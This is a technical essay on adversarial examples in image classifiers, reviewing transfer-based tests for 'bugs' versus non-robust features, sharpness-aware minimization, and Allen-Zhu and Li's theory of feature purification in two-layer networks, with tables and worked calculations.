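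Crawford and colleagues count the examples with scores below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Even 0.10 is a strict cutoff. With two classes, an ensemble might assign 95% probability to the right answer on unmodified images. If the distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as is usual, a drop to 90% already gives a score of about 0.10, and the ensemble's answer changes only at about 0.54. Many examples that score above 0.10 would therefore leave the ensemble's answer unchanged.

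They checked the idea behind the score in two ways, first by repeating Nakkiran's experiment. Networks trained on ordinary relabelled examples reached 62.0% test accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. With non-transferring examples, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8% respectively, close to or below chance.

For the second check, they attacked test images with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and then applied the random flips, crops, rotations of up to 2 degrees and colour shifts used in training. Training with these changes pushes a network towards features that survive them, so a perturbation that uses the same features should survive them too. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's target label 95.1% of the time. The non-transferring ones kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original image's label. Nakkiran's loss may contribute to this difference by rewarding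 perturbations that strengthen the original class.

### How often ordinary attacks produce bugs

The main experiment used ordinary PGD with 100 steps, aimed at a chosen wrong class, against ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network was trained with a perturbation limit of 8/255. In this table, a successful attack counts as a "bug" if its score is below 0.10 and as a use of non-robust features otherwise. Bugs are reported as a share of *successful* attacks.

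| ℓ∞ limit | Clean training: robust accuracy | Clean training: bugs | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The share of bugs depends a lot on the cutoff. For the cleanly trained network at 1/255, it is 64.3% with a cutoff of 0.10, 51.4% with 0.05 and 23.1% with 0.01. With all three cutoffs, weak attacks often find bugs, while strong attacks nearly always affect the other networks as well.

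Bugs still exist at larger limits, because every perturbation of size 3/255 is also allowed at 8/255. But PGD keeps lowering its loss for as long as the limit permits, and a larger limit lets it do so by changing features common to all the networks. The shares describe only the perturbations that PGD finds, not all those an attacker could find.

In the table, bugs make up 36.6% of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network at 8/255, compared with 0.2% for the cleanly trained one, but attacks on the adversarially trained network succeed much less often. At 3/255 the attack reduces the cleanly trained network's accuracy from 94.1% to 3.7%, so bugs fool it on roughly 36 of every 100 test images. The adversarially trained network's accuracy falls only from 87.8% to 83.2%, so bugs can account for at most 5 images in 100. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects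 against bugs as well as making the learned features more robust. Their figures support this at small limits, but at 8/255 bugs still fool the adversarially trained network on about 10 images in 100, which is hard to reconcile with the "striking resilience" they describe.

Their results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, fit the conclusion better. At 5/255, bugs made up 21.5% of successful attacks after clean training and 14.2% after adversarial training, although the second network was also far harder to fool.

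### Sharpness-aware minimization

If bugs are narrow blind spots, a training method that avoids sharp changes in the loss might remove them without touching the features. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a candidate. It has the same form as adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the input:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v, x, y) ]

Here ρ is the largest allowed size of v, the change to the weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that SAM raised robust accuracy from 3.4% to 25.4% at a small ℓ2 limit of 32/255, and clean accuracy from 76.0% to 78.7%. They argued that SAM makes networks rely more on robust features. To support this, they analysed a linear classifier on data like those of Tsipras and colleagues, with one robust coordinate and many weak ones of mean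 η·y. Adversarial training with limit ε multiplies the relative weight of the robust coordinate by η/(η − ε), which doubles it when ε is half of η. SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε², where ε is now the limit on the weight change. When ε = 0.1, this increases the relative weight by only 0.7%, which seems too little to explain a 22-point rise in robust accuracy.

Crawford and colleagues explain the jump differently. In their SAM-trained network, bugs made up 27.8% of successful attacks at 1/255 instead of 64.3%, and 16.2% at 3/255 instead of 39.6%. To measure how brittle the shared features were, they computed the perturbation from the ensemble alone, so that it had to use features the networks share, and recorded the smallest size that fooled the attacked network. The average ℓ∞ size was 0.013 after both clean training and SAM, and 0.051 after adversarial training. By this measure, SAM leaves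 the shared features as brittle as clean training does, while adversarial training makes them about four times as hard to manipulate.

The robust accuracies are consistent with this. At a perturbation limit of 1/255, SAM raises robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. If the SAM network's clean accuracy is also about 94%, bugs fool it on roughly 4 images in 100 instead of 18, while other perturbations fool it on about 11 instead of 10. Nearly all of the gain at this limit would then come from removing bugs.

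It is less certain that flatness is the reason. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around example images and found narrower dips around bugs than around other adversarial examples, but this is sharpness with respect to the input, while SAM targets sharpness with respect to the weights. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that SAM often increases standard measures of sharpness in the weights. SAM may also change features in ways that a test of brittleness misses. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) finds that SAM improves how networks represent features that are hard to learn.

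Bugs may also not be confined to small isolated pockets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which the network's answer changes within a short distance. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so the nearby wrong answers fill large connected regions. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. The researchers did not separate bugs from features, and such a region could contain both.

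### Why rebuilt images give so little robustness

Bugs might also explain a puzzle from the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which clean training on images rebuilt from a robust network gave some robustness, but far less than adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues repeated it with ℓ∞ attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 3/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
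| Clean training, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Clean training, images rebuilt from the robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Clean training, images rebuilt from the clean network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

At 8/255, which allows much larger perturbations than the original experiment's ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the rebuilt images give no advantage over the control. Li and colleagues had found a similar gap, with 12.37% robust accuracy at 4/255, and concluded that robust features alone are not enough because some of the vulnerability lies in the model. On that view, a network can learn robust features from the rebuilt images and still have bugs that make it vulnerable.

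The scores support the opposite conclusion, because at 8/255 only 9.6% of successful attacks on the network trained on rebuilt images scored below 0.10. Most of the successful attacks also affected the other networks, so Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the rebuilt images. When they used this network to rebuild the images again, the results looked like those from a cleanly trained network, with little visible trace of their intended class.

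Their explanation is that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, so a network that learns from the rebuilt images without adversarial training can pick out just the non-robust parts. They cite *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which argues that the two kinds of feature are entangled and finds that adversarial examples made for a robust network fool standard networks more often than those made for a standard one. If this is right, the rebuilding never fully removed non-robust features, and the experiment understates what robust features could do alone. Alternatively, networks trained on the same rebuilt images could share artefacts of the rebuilding, and these would count towards the score as if they were features of the data.

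### Is transfer between seeds a fair test?

The score depends on the assumption that a perturbation changes a feature of the data if and only if it also affects networks trained from other seeds. Crawford and colleagues support this with earlier findings that networks trained from different seeds learn very similar decision boundaries. They add that bugs and feature-based examples probably lie on a continuum, and that the assumption may fail where results vary a lot between training runs.

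A perturbation can transfer without using a broadly useful feature. Networks that differ only in their seeds share an architecture, a training objective and a dataset, so they could share a weakness that comes from any of these. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks with different objectives, even when the architecture is the same. Other accounts attribute transfer to contamination that clean training adds to every network (Allen-Zhu and Li) or to similar overlaps between stored features (Gorton and Lewis). A high transfer score is compatible with all of these explanations.

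An attack can also fail to transfer even when it changes a useful feature of the data. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an experiment with handwritten 3s and 7s in which two central pixels had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3, so the product of the two pixels predicted the digit perfectly. A quadratic classifier used this product, and changing whether the signs matched fooled it. The same change did not affect a linear classifier, which can't compute the product.

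Networks with the same architecture also differ, though they should differ less. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) used two ResNet-18 networks that started from the same weights but saw the training images in different orders. They perturbed each image so that the two networks predicted different random classes. New networks trained on these images reached between 50% and 59% accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set, whichever of the two classes served as the label. A single perturbation thus contained learnable features of both classes, which the two original networks weighted differently. Because the targets were random, robust features may also have leaked into the perturbations. Crawford and colleagues' score works in this case because it registers movement towards any class. But if only one network in five learns some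 useful feature, an attack on that feature will look like a bug.

A more direct test would be to collect the low-scoring examples that ordinary weak attacks produce, relabel them and train a new network on them. Crawford and colleagues trained only on examples made with Nakkiran's loss, which pushes out features of the target class. In the 64.3% of successful attacks at 1/255, the perturbation exploits something the other four networks mostly lack, but we don't yet know whether a new network would learn anything from it.

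## Allen-Zhu and Li's two-layer network after clean training

Relabelling and transfer experiments can show that a perturbation affects other networks, but they don't show how training made a network vulnerable. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li used data simple enough for proofs and followed a small network's weights from random initialization to the end of clean training. They proved that the network learns the right features but also picks up a faint trace of all the others. An attacker can use these traces to reverse the network's answer on almost every input.

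### Inputs built from a dictionary

The data follow a sparse coding model, in which each input combines a few vectors from a large fixed dictionary. Such models are common for images and text. In an image, a dictionary vector could be a short edge at a particular place and angle, and a picture would contain only a small selection of all possible edges. In symbols,

x = Mz + ξ

The input x is a list of d numbers. The dictionary M consists of d vectors M₁, …, M_d, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The list z gives the amount of each dictionary vector in x, and ξ is noise.

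About k of the d entries of z are nonzero, where k is much smaller than d, and each nonzero entry has an absolute value between 1/√k and 1. The entries are independent, positive and negative values are equally likely, and z has a length of about 1.

The label is

y = sign⟨w*, z⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum w*₁z₁ + … + w*_d z_d. The weights w* are fixed and all of roughly the same size, so every active entry casts a vote for one class or the other, and no dictionary vector matters much more than the rest.

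The noise can be longer than the signal Mz. Suppose d is a million, k is 145 and the noise is three times as long as the signal. The noise spreads over a million directions, so the amount along any one dictionary vector is typically 0.003, while an active entry is at least 1/√145 ≈ 0.083. Someone who knows the dictionary can therefore easily tell which entries are active. The model also allows extra noise along individual dictionary vectors, as long as it stays smaller than an active entry.

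### Two classifiers for the same data

Because the dictionary vectors are at right angles, the product ⟨Mⱼ, x⟩ recovers zⱼ up to noise. The obvious classifier computes all d of these products and adds them up with the weights w*:

sign Σⱼ w*ⱼ ⟨Mⱼ, x⟩ = sign⟨Mw*, x⟩

The vector Mw* = w*₁M₁ + … + w*_d M_d is a single direction that contains a little of every dictionary vector. Without noise, the linear classifier that uses this direction is always right, and the sum whose sign it takes typically has an absolute value of about 1.

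It is also very fragile. Mw* has a length of about √d, so an attacker who moves the input a distance τ along it, towards the wrong class, shifts the sum by τ√d. This reverses the answer once τ exceeds about 1/√d, which is 0.001 in the example. The attack changes each of the million products by only a millionth, but it changes them all in the same direction.

A better classifier ignores any product that is too small to come from an active entry. Write uⱼ for ⟨Mⱼ, x⟩ and take

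sign Σⱼ w*ⱼ uⱼ · 1(|uⱼ| ≥ 1/(2√k))

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Leaving noise aside, a perturbation shorter than 1/(2√k) can't lift an inactive entry over the threshold or push an active one below it. The attacker can then only adjust the k active terms, and a perturbation of length τ shifts their sum by at most about τ√k. To reverse a sum of about 1, τ has to be close to 1/√k, or 0.083 in the example. The threshold thus makes the classifier about 80 times harder to fool.

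Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that no linear classifier, however it is trained, can withstand perturbations as large as those their adversarially trained network withstands. Robustness on these data therefore requires a nonlinearity, such as the threshold.

### The network

A two-layer network can apply such thresholds. The one in the proofs computes

f(x) = Σᵢ [ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b) ]

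and predicts the sign of f(x). ReLU(u) is the larger of u and 0, the most common way to make a network nonlinear. The expression in square brackets is zero whenever ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ lies between −b and b. Beyond that range, it equals ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ moved towards zero by b. Each hidden neuron is therefore inactive on small values and nearly linear on large ones. The network is symmetric, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, and the labels have the same symmetry.

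Training adjusts only the weight vectors wᵢ, which start out random and become the network's learned features. The output weights stay fixed at +1 and −1, and the threshold b rises during training on a schedule that Allen-Zhu and Li set by hand. The number of neurons is somewhat larger than d.

This architecture can express a robust solution. If each neuron pointed along one dictionary vector, with the sign of w*ⱼ, and b were somewhat below 1/√k, the network would behave much like the thresholded classifier. The theory is about whether clean training reaches this solution.

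### How neurons come to specialize

At the start of training, each weight vector has a small random overlap ⟨wᵢ, Mⱼ⟩, of typical size σ₀, with every dictionary vector. In a space of a million dimensions, the weight vector's length is about 1,000σ₀, and the largest of its million overlaps is usually about 4.9σ₀. So even the best-matching dictionary vector makes up only about half a percent of the weight vector's length.

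Among ten million neurons, the one that best matches a given dictionary vector has an overlap with it of about 5.2σ₀, with the right sign. Each dictionary vector therefore has a few neurons whose overlap with it is slightly larger than a typical neuron's overlap with any dictionary vector. Allen-Zhu and Li call these neurons lottery winners, after the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that a small part of a network with lucky starting weights can account for most of the trained network's performance.

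Training turns this small lead into a large one. An input changes a neuron's weights only if it takes the neuron's value past the threshold, because below that the output is constant and the gradient is zero. For a neuron more aligned with Mⱼ, these inputs tend to have a large zⱼ. On such inputs zⱼ helps to determine the label, so each update adds a little of Mⱼ to the weights. The neuron then responds more strongly to the same kind of input, and the next update is more reliable.

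The threshold rises in the meantime, so overlaps that grow too slowly no longer lift a neuron above it and stop growing. By the end, each winner points almost entirely along one dictionary vector and is inactive on most inputs that lack that vector. A neuron that had no clear lead at the start remains small.

The sign of the initial overlap matters because the output weights are fixed. A neuron pointing along −Mⱼ can't help the network when w*ⱼ is positive, since its output weight can't change sign to compensate. The gradient shrinks such an overlap, so the neuron loses its initial lead.

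### Where the dense mixture comes from

If this were all that happened, clean training would end with a robust network. But the same updates also add a little of every other dictionary vector. To see why, look at the average update to one neuron, which is proportional to

E[ s(x) · y · 1(|⟨wᵢ, x⟩| > b) · x ]

The factor s(x) is positive, and it is larger for inputs that the network classifies badly. Early in training it is roughly the same for every input, so we can leave it out.

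Suppose the neuron already points mostly along Mⱼ. It is then active when zⱼ is active, which happens for a fraction k/d of the inputs. We want to know how much the update adds along each dictionary vector.

- Along Mⱼ itself, it adds E[y · zⱼ]. The condition that the neuron is active makes no difference here, since zⱼ is zero on the other inputs anyway.
- Along any other vector M_l, it adds about (k/d) · E[y · z_l]. The entries are independent, so whether zⱼ is active has little to do with z_l, and the neuron simply sees a fraction k/d of the usual correlation.

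The correlations E[y · zⱼ] can be estimated from the product y · ⟨w*, z⟩, which equals |⟨w*, z⟩| and averages about 1. This average is the sum of the d terms w*ⱼ · E[y · zⱼ], and no entry contributes much more than another, so E[y · zⱼ] is about w*ⱼ/d. The update therefore adds w*ⱼ/d along the neuron's own dictionary vector and (k/d) · w*_l/d along each of the others.

With k = 145 and d = 10⁶, the addition along another vector is smaller by a factor of about 7,000. But it has the same sign at every update, so it accumulates instead of averaging out. Added up over all the dictionary vectors, these small pieces form a multiple of Mw*. If we scale the neuron so that its main part has length 1, it ends up as roughly

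wᵢ ≈ w*ⱼ Mⱼ + (k/d) · Mw*

The first term is the pure feature, and the second is the dense mixture, which points along the direction used by the fragile linear classifier. The mixture contains a million pieces of size 0.000145, so its length is k/√d ≈ 0.145, and it turns the neuron only about 8 degrees away from Mⱼ. In this theory, adversarial training removes the mixture, which would turn the neuron back by the same angle, compared with about 43 degrees in the earlier Gaussian example.

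Microsoft Research, in its plain-language account, describes the mixture as highly correlated with the average input but hardly correlated with any particular one. The inputs average to zero in this model, so the relevant average is of y·x, the input multiplied by its label. This average points exactly along Mw* if all the entries of w* have the same size. A single noiseless input is almost perpendicular to Mw*, with a cosine of about 0.001, because ⟨Mw*, x⟩ is about 1 while Mw* has a length of about 1,000.

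Clean training does not favor removing the mixture. On an unmodified input, the mixture moves the output slightly in the correct direction, so removing it would slightly increase the loss.

### An example with a million dimensions

To estimate the mixture's effect on the output, we assume one neuron per dictionary vector, ignore constant factors and keep d = 10⁶ and k = 145 (about d^0.36). An unmodified input activates about 145 neurons, and their pure parts add up to an output of size about 1.

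The mixture in each active neuron contributes (k/d) · ⟨Mw*, x⟩. Without noise, ⟨Mw*, x⟩ is about 1, so one neuron contributes about 0.000145, and the 145 active neurons together contribute k²/d ≈ 0.02. This is 2% of the signal, too little to matter for clean accuracy.

An attacker who moves the input by 1/√k ≈ 0.083 along Mw*, towards the wrong class, changes the product ⟨Mw*, x⟩ by √d/√k ≈ 83. Each active neuron multiplies this change by k/d, which gives about 0.012. Together, the 145 neurons shift the output by about 1.7, which is more than enough to reverse a signal of 1.

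The same perturbation hardly affects the pure parts. It changes each product ⟨Mⱼ, x⟩ by about 0.00008, which adds up to only 0.01 over the 145 active neurons. The inactive neurons stay inactive, because the value of each changes by about 0.012, well below a threshold such as 1/(2√k) ≈ 0.042.

| Source of the change in output | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pure parts, unmodified input | 1 | 1 |
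| Mixtures, unmodified input | k²/d | 0.02 |
| Pure parts, dense perturbation of size 1/√k | √(k/d) | 0.01 |
| Mixtures, dense perturbation of size 1/√k | k√k/√d | 1.7 |

Random noise of the same total size, 0.083, would typically shift the output by only about 0.002, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to Mw*. Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same contrast in real networks.

An attacker can get most of the direction from the network's gradient without knowing the dictionary. For a given input, the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the active neurons. The pure parts of these vectors point in 145 directions at right angles to each other, so their sum has a length of only √145 ≈ 12, but the 145 mixtures all point the same way and add up to a length of about 21. Even a single step of the fast gradient method would therefore move the input mainly along Mw*, and would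 reverse a signal of 1 at a distance of about 0.04.

### What clean training provably produces

Allen-Zhu and Li turn this reasoning into two theorems about clean training. They assume random starting weights, a small enough learning rate and a number of training examples that is at least some polynomial in d. After enough steps, with high probability, the network f satisfies

Pr[ sign f(x) = y ] ≥ 1 − o(1)

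Pr[ sign f(x + δ) = y for every ‖δ‖₂ ≤ τ ] ≤ o(1)

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as d grows. The first line is the clean accuracy, which approaches 100%. The second is the robust accuracy, which approaches zero.

The second line requires a perturbation radius τ somewhat larger than √d/k², which is about 0.048 in the example. At √d/k², the shift through the mixtures, τ · k²/√d, reaches the size of the signal. If Mw* is spread evenly over the input coordinates, an ℓ∞ limit of about 1/k², or 0.00005 in the example, is enough.

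More training data would not prevent the mixture, because it comes from the average update over all possible inputs. A larger sample only brings the actual updates closer to that average. Unlike in Nakkiran's example with black and white images, every label is correct and the network does not overfit.

The calculation also shows how sparse the data must be. On natural inputs, the mixtures contribute k²/d of the output, which stays small only if k is well below √d. The mixtures make the network weaker than the pure features would be only if √d/k² is below 1/√k, which means that k must be above the cube root of d. For d = 10⁶, this leaves a window between 100 and 1,000 active entries:

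| Active entries k | Mixtures' share of a natural output | Radius that flips the answer through the mixtures | Approximate limit for pure features, 1/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 145 | 2% | 0.048 | 0.083 |
| 500 | 25% | 0.004 | 0.045 |

With 50 active entries, clean training would still create mixtures, but an attacker would do better to change the active features directly. With 500, the mixtures are very easy to exploit and also contribute noticeably to the output on clean data.

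The proof gives less detail about individual neurons than the formula for wᵢ suggests. Several neurons can win the lottery for the same dictionary vector, and the proof bounds the mixture in all of them together, not in each one. One winner could therefore be cleaner than another. This doesn't change the conclusion about robustness, which depends on the sum.

### Why the same perturbation fools other networks

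The attack in the example moves the input along −y · Mw*. This direction depends on the dictionary M, the weights w* that define the labels, and the input's class y, but not on the network's starting weights or on which examples were in the training set.

A network started from different random weights will have different lottery winners. Neuron 12 may learn M₇ in one network and M₉₀₀ in the other. But the average update adds the same mixture to both, so they become vulnerable in the same direction, and a perturbation made for one will usually fool the other. In this model, a single perturbation for each class can fool the network on almost every input.

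This account of transfer does not require the features to overlap. The dictionary has as many vectors as the input has dimensions, all at right angles to one another, so a network could in principle keep the features completely separate. The trained neurons overlap because of the mixtures.

A perturbation along Mw* affects every network, so under Crawford and colleagues' score it would count as a use of non-robust features, not as a bug. But Allen-Zhu and Li regard the dense mixture as contamination.

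### Is the dense direction a useful non-robust feature?

Under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, the input feature f(x) = ⟨Mw*, x⟩ is useful but non-robust. Without noise, f has a variance of about 1. It is useful because its correlation with the label is about 0.8 when many entries are active. An attack of radius τ lowers this correlation by τ√d. In the example, the correlation becomes negative at a radius of about 0.0008, so f is non-robust at any larger radius.

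Noise can make f a poor classifier on its own. If the noise is three times as long as the signal, f equals the true score ⟨w*, z⟩, which varies by about 1, plus noise that varies by about 3. Its correlation with the label falls to 0.25, and its sign matches the label only about 60% of the time. The thresholded classifier removes nearly all of this noise and is still right about 99% of the time. The dense direction remains "useful", because the definition requires only some correlation.

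So the two sides can agree that a useful non-robust feature exists in these data but disagree about what it does for the network. On the replacement view, a network relies on such features for part of its clean accuracy, but in this model the network barely relies on the dense direction. The pure features already contain the label information, and the mixtures add 2% to the output.

The definitions can't distinguish these cases because they apply to one function at a time and ignore what the rest of the network computes. They also classify each pure feature as non-robust at a radius of 0.02, even though the sum of the pure features is robust at that radius. A single pure feature is the thresholded product uⱼ · 1(|uⱼ| ≥ 1/(2√k)), with the sign of w*ⱼ. It is nonzero on only 145 inputs in a million, and its correlation with the label is weak. An attacker who puts the whole perturbation into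 this one feature can make the correlation negative at a radius of about 0.8/k, or 0.0055. The sum is robust because the attacker can't put the whole perturbation into all 145 active features at once.

The fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features can't all be robust features contaminated with irrelevant coordinates. The dense mixture is a different kind of contamination, because each of its pieces correlates slightly with the label.

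Suppose we move every input in the example a distance of 0.05 along Mw* towards the opposite class and label it as that class. This shifts ⟨Mw*, x⟩ by 50, which outweighs the original value of about 1, so the dense direction now predicts the new label perfectly. A linear classifier that learns this direction from the relabelled inputs would correctly classify all unmodified inputs without noise and about 60% of them with the heavy noise. Such contamination can therefore pass the fixed-target test. It is less clear what a new ReLU network would learn, because it could also learn the pure features with the wrong signs.

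This weakens one argument against purification. The fixed-target experiment shows that some perturbations carry information about the label, but that information could come from the dense mixtures that clean training adds to otherwise robust features, rather than from separate features that the network uses in place of robust ones. Finding out whether real networks contain such mixtures requires measuring their weights.

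### Which assumptions carry the result

Sparsity matters most. It gives the mixtures almost no effect on clean data, since each neuron picks up only a small mixture and few neurons are active on any natural input. It also makes a robust network possible, because a threshold can separate active entries from small changes. The mixtures' share of a natural output is k²/d, which grows with the number of active entries, k. Once k reaches about √d, the mixtures contribute as much as the pure features even on clean data.

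The threshold b matters almost as much. With b = 0, the two ReLU terms in each neuron add up to ⟨wᵢ, x⟩, so the network is linear and no more robust than the classifier that uses Mw*. Raising b by hand ensures that neurons are inactive on most inputs and specialize. Ordinary networks learn their thresholds (as biases equal to −b) together with the other weights, and the proof does not show that learned thresholds would rise in the same way. If they stayed low, neurons would be active on more than a fraction k/d of inputs, and by the same calculation their mixtures would be larger.

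The fixed output weights look less important. If training could change neuron i's output weight aᵢ, the update to wᵢ would be multiplied by aᵢ in every direction, including Mⱼ, so the ratio k/d between the mixture's pieces and the pure feature would stay the same. Fixing these weights does simplify the rest of the proof, since it determines in advance which sign each neuron has to learn.

The calculation also assumes that the entries of z are independent. Every neuron picks up the same mixture because knowing that zⱼ is active doesn't help predict which other entries are active. In photographs, however, features occur together. A neuron that responds to wheels would be active on many images with windows and roads and few with fur, so the average of those inputs would differ from the average for a neuron that responds to ears. The same mechanism would then give each neuron its own mixture,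 probably with more structure than an even sum of all the features. Microsoft Research similarly notes that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity, so their mixtures might have properties other than density, and reports that the researchers regard their finding as "very provisional".

The two versions of the abstract also differ in how much they attribute to dense mixtures. The version on Microsoft's page for *Feature Purification* says adversarial examples exist "due to" these mixtures, while the preprint version calls them only "one of the causes". The weaker claim is the most that a proof for one kind of data and one small network can support.

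## The same network after adversarial training

After clean training, the weight vector of each specialized neuron in this network points mainly along one dictionary vector but also contains a dense mixture of all the others. If this mixture is the whole problem, adversarial training only has to remove it and keep the main part of each weight vector. Allen-Zhu and Li generalize this into the principle of feature purification. They argue that adversarial training mostly purifies a small part of each feature the network learned from clean data, rather than teaching it new robust features or removing the ones it has.

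### Three conditions on the weights

Write wᵢ⁽⁰⁾ for the random starting weights of neuron i, wᵢ for its weights after clean training, and wᵢ′ for its weights after adversarial training that starts from wᵢ. To compare two weight vectors, Allen-Zhu and Li use the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them:

θ(u, v) = |⟨u, v⟩| / (‖u‖₂ · ‖v‖₂)

This is 1 if the vectors lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. The principle then has three parts:

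1. For most neurons, θ(wᵢ⁽⁰⁾, wᵢ) and θ(wᵢ⁽⁰⁾, wᵢ′) are both at most a small constant, such as 0.2.
2. For most neurons, θ(wᵢ, wᵢ′) is at least a large constant, such as 0.8.
3. For most pairs of different neurons i and j, θ(wᵢ, wⱼ′) is at most a small constant, such as 0.2.

The second condition is the main claim, but it would be trivial without the other two. If training barely moved the weights, wᵢ and wᵢ′ would be similar just because both were still close to wᵢ⁽⁰⁾. And if all the neurons pointed in roughly the same direction, any neuron before adversarial training would resemble any neuron after it.

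The earlier example, with a million dictionary vectors of which about 145 are active in each input, easily meets all three conditions. A neuron's random starting weights have a cosine of about 0.005 with the dictionary vector it later learns. Removing the mixture turns the neuron by about 8 degrees, which gives θ(wᵢ, wᵢ′) ≈ 0.99. Neurons that learn different dictionary vectors are almost perpendicular. But in the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, the weight vector turned by 43 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.73 and narrowly fails the second condition.

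We can't tell from high cosines alone whether the part a neuron lost was contamination, because a weight vector that loses a small but useful signal may also turn by only 8 degrees. The conditions can rule out wholesale replacement of features, but to show that the lost part was of no use to the network, we need to know what it contained, which we do in this model because we know the dictionary.

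### How the attack removes the mixture

The algorithm is ordinary adversarial training of the hidden weights, except that it starts from the cleanly trained network. The attack A can be any procedure that keeps its perturbations within the radius τ, such as the fast gradient method (FGM).

Starting from the cleanly trained network makes the proof easier, because the neurons have already specialized and the mixtures already give the attack a consistent direction. It also makes it possible to compare each neuron before and after adversarial training, as the second condition requires.

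To see why perturbed inputs remove the mixture, take a neuron that has learned Mⱼ and look at the inputs that activate it. Each contributes an update proportional to

s(x) · y · (x + δ)

where s(x) is larger for inputs that the network classifies badly. For simplicity, let every entry of w* be 1 and leave s(x) aside. On unmodified inputs, δ is zero and the update is y·x. Averaged over the inputs that activate the neuron, it adds 1/k ≈ 0.0069 along Mⱼ and 1/d = 0.000001 along every other dictionary vector. The second, tiny push is the one that built up the mixture.

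Now let the attacker move each input a distance τ along Mw*, towards the wrong class, so that δ = −y · τ · Mw*/√d. Since y² = 1, the product y·δ is −τ · Mw*/√d for both classes. It subtracts τ/√d along every dictionary vector. With τ = 0.06, the average update becomes:

| Direction of the update | Unmodified inputs | Perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own dictionary vector | +0.0069 | +0.0068 |
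| Each other dictionary vector | +0.000001 | −0.000059 |

The attack hardly affects the neuron's main part, but it reverses the push on the mixture and makes it about 59 times stronger. The factor s(x) widens the difference because, after clean training, the network classifies unmodified inputs well, so they produce small updates, while it misclassifies the attacked inputs, which produce large ones.

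The attack works as a training signal because it always moves the input along the mixture and against the label. Random noise of the same size would not have this effect. Its direction is independent of the label, so y·δ averages to zero and the update is the same as for unmodified inputs.

As the mixture shrinks, the network's gradient turns away from Mw* and towards the pure parts of the active neurons. The attack follows the gradient, so the push against the mixture weakens. By the same rough calculation, the two pushes balance when the mixture has shrunk to about 1% of its original size. A perturbation of 0.06 along Mw* then shifts the output by only 0.01, compared with about 1.3 before.

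With the mixture nearly gone, the attack acts mostly on the pure parts. It subtracts τ/√k from the update along each active neuron's own dictionary vector, while the inputs add 1/k. Adversarial training therefore keeps strengthening the features that clean training found as long as the attack radius τ is below 1/√k, or 0.083 here, and would start to weaken them at a larger radius.

### What the theorem guarantees

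Theorem 5.3 makes this precise for radii τ somewhat smaller than 1/√k. After clean training and then enough steps of adversarial training, the following holds with high probability:

- The network withstands the attack used in training: Pr[ sign f(x + A(f, x, y)) = y ] ≥ 1 − o(1).
- If that attack is FGM, the network withstands every attack of the same radius: Pr[ sign f(x + δ) = y for every ‖δ‖₂ ≤ τ ] ≥ 1 − o(1).
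- The total change in the hidden weights during adversarial training is of lower order than the weights themselves.

The first guarantee can't be stronger because it covers any attack within the radius, including one that leaves every input unchanged. Training against that attack is the same as clean training.

The second result is much stronger. FGM takes a single step, yet training against it protects the network no matter how long an attacker searches. The thresholds make this possible because a perturbation within the radius is generally too small to switch a neuron on or off. The output therefore changes almost linearly with δ, and for a linear function one step along the gradient is already the worst perturbation. Deep networks for photographs are not so simple, and when Mądry and colleagues trained theirs against one-step attacks, the networks gained no resistance to PGD.

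The third guarantee is the version of the purification principle that Allen-Zhu and Li can prove. The mixture makes up about 2% of a neuron's squared length in the example and about k²/d in general, a fraction that shrinks to zero as d grows.

Clean training fails at radii above about √d/k², and adversarial training succeeds below about 1/√k. With a million dictionary vectors, the range in between looks like this:

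| Active entries k | Clean training fails above | Adversarial training succeeds below | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| 145 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 0.071 | 2.8 |
| 250 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 4.0 |

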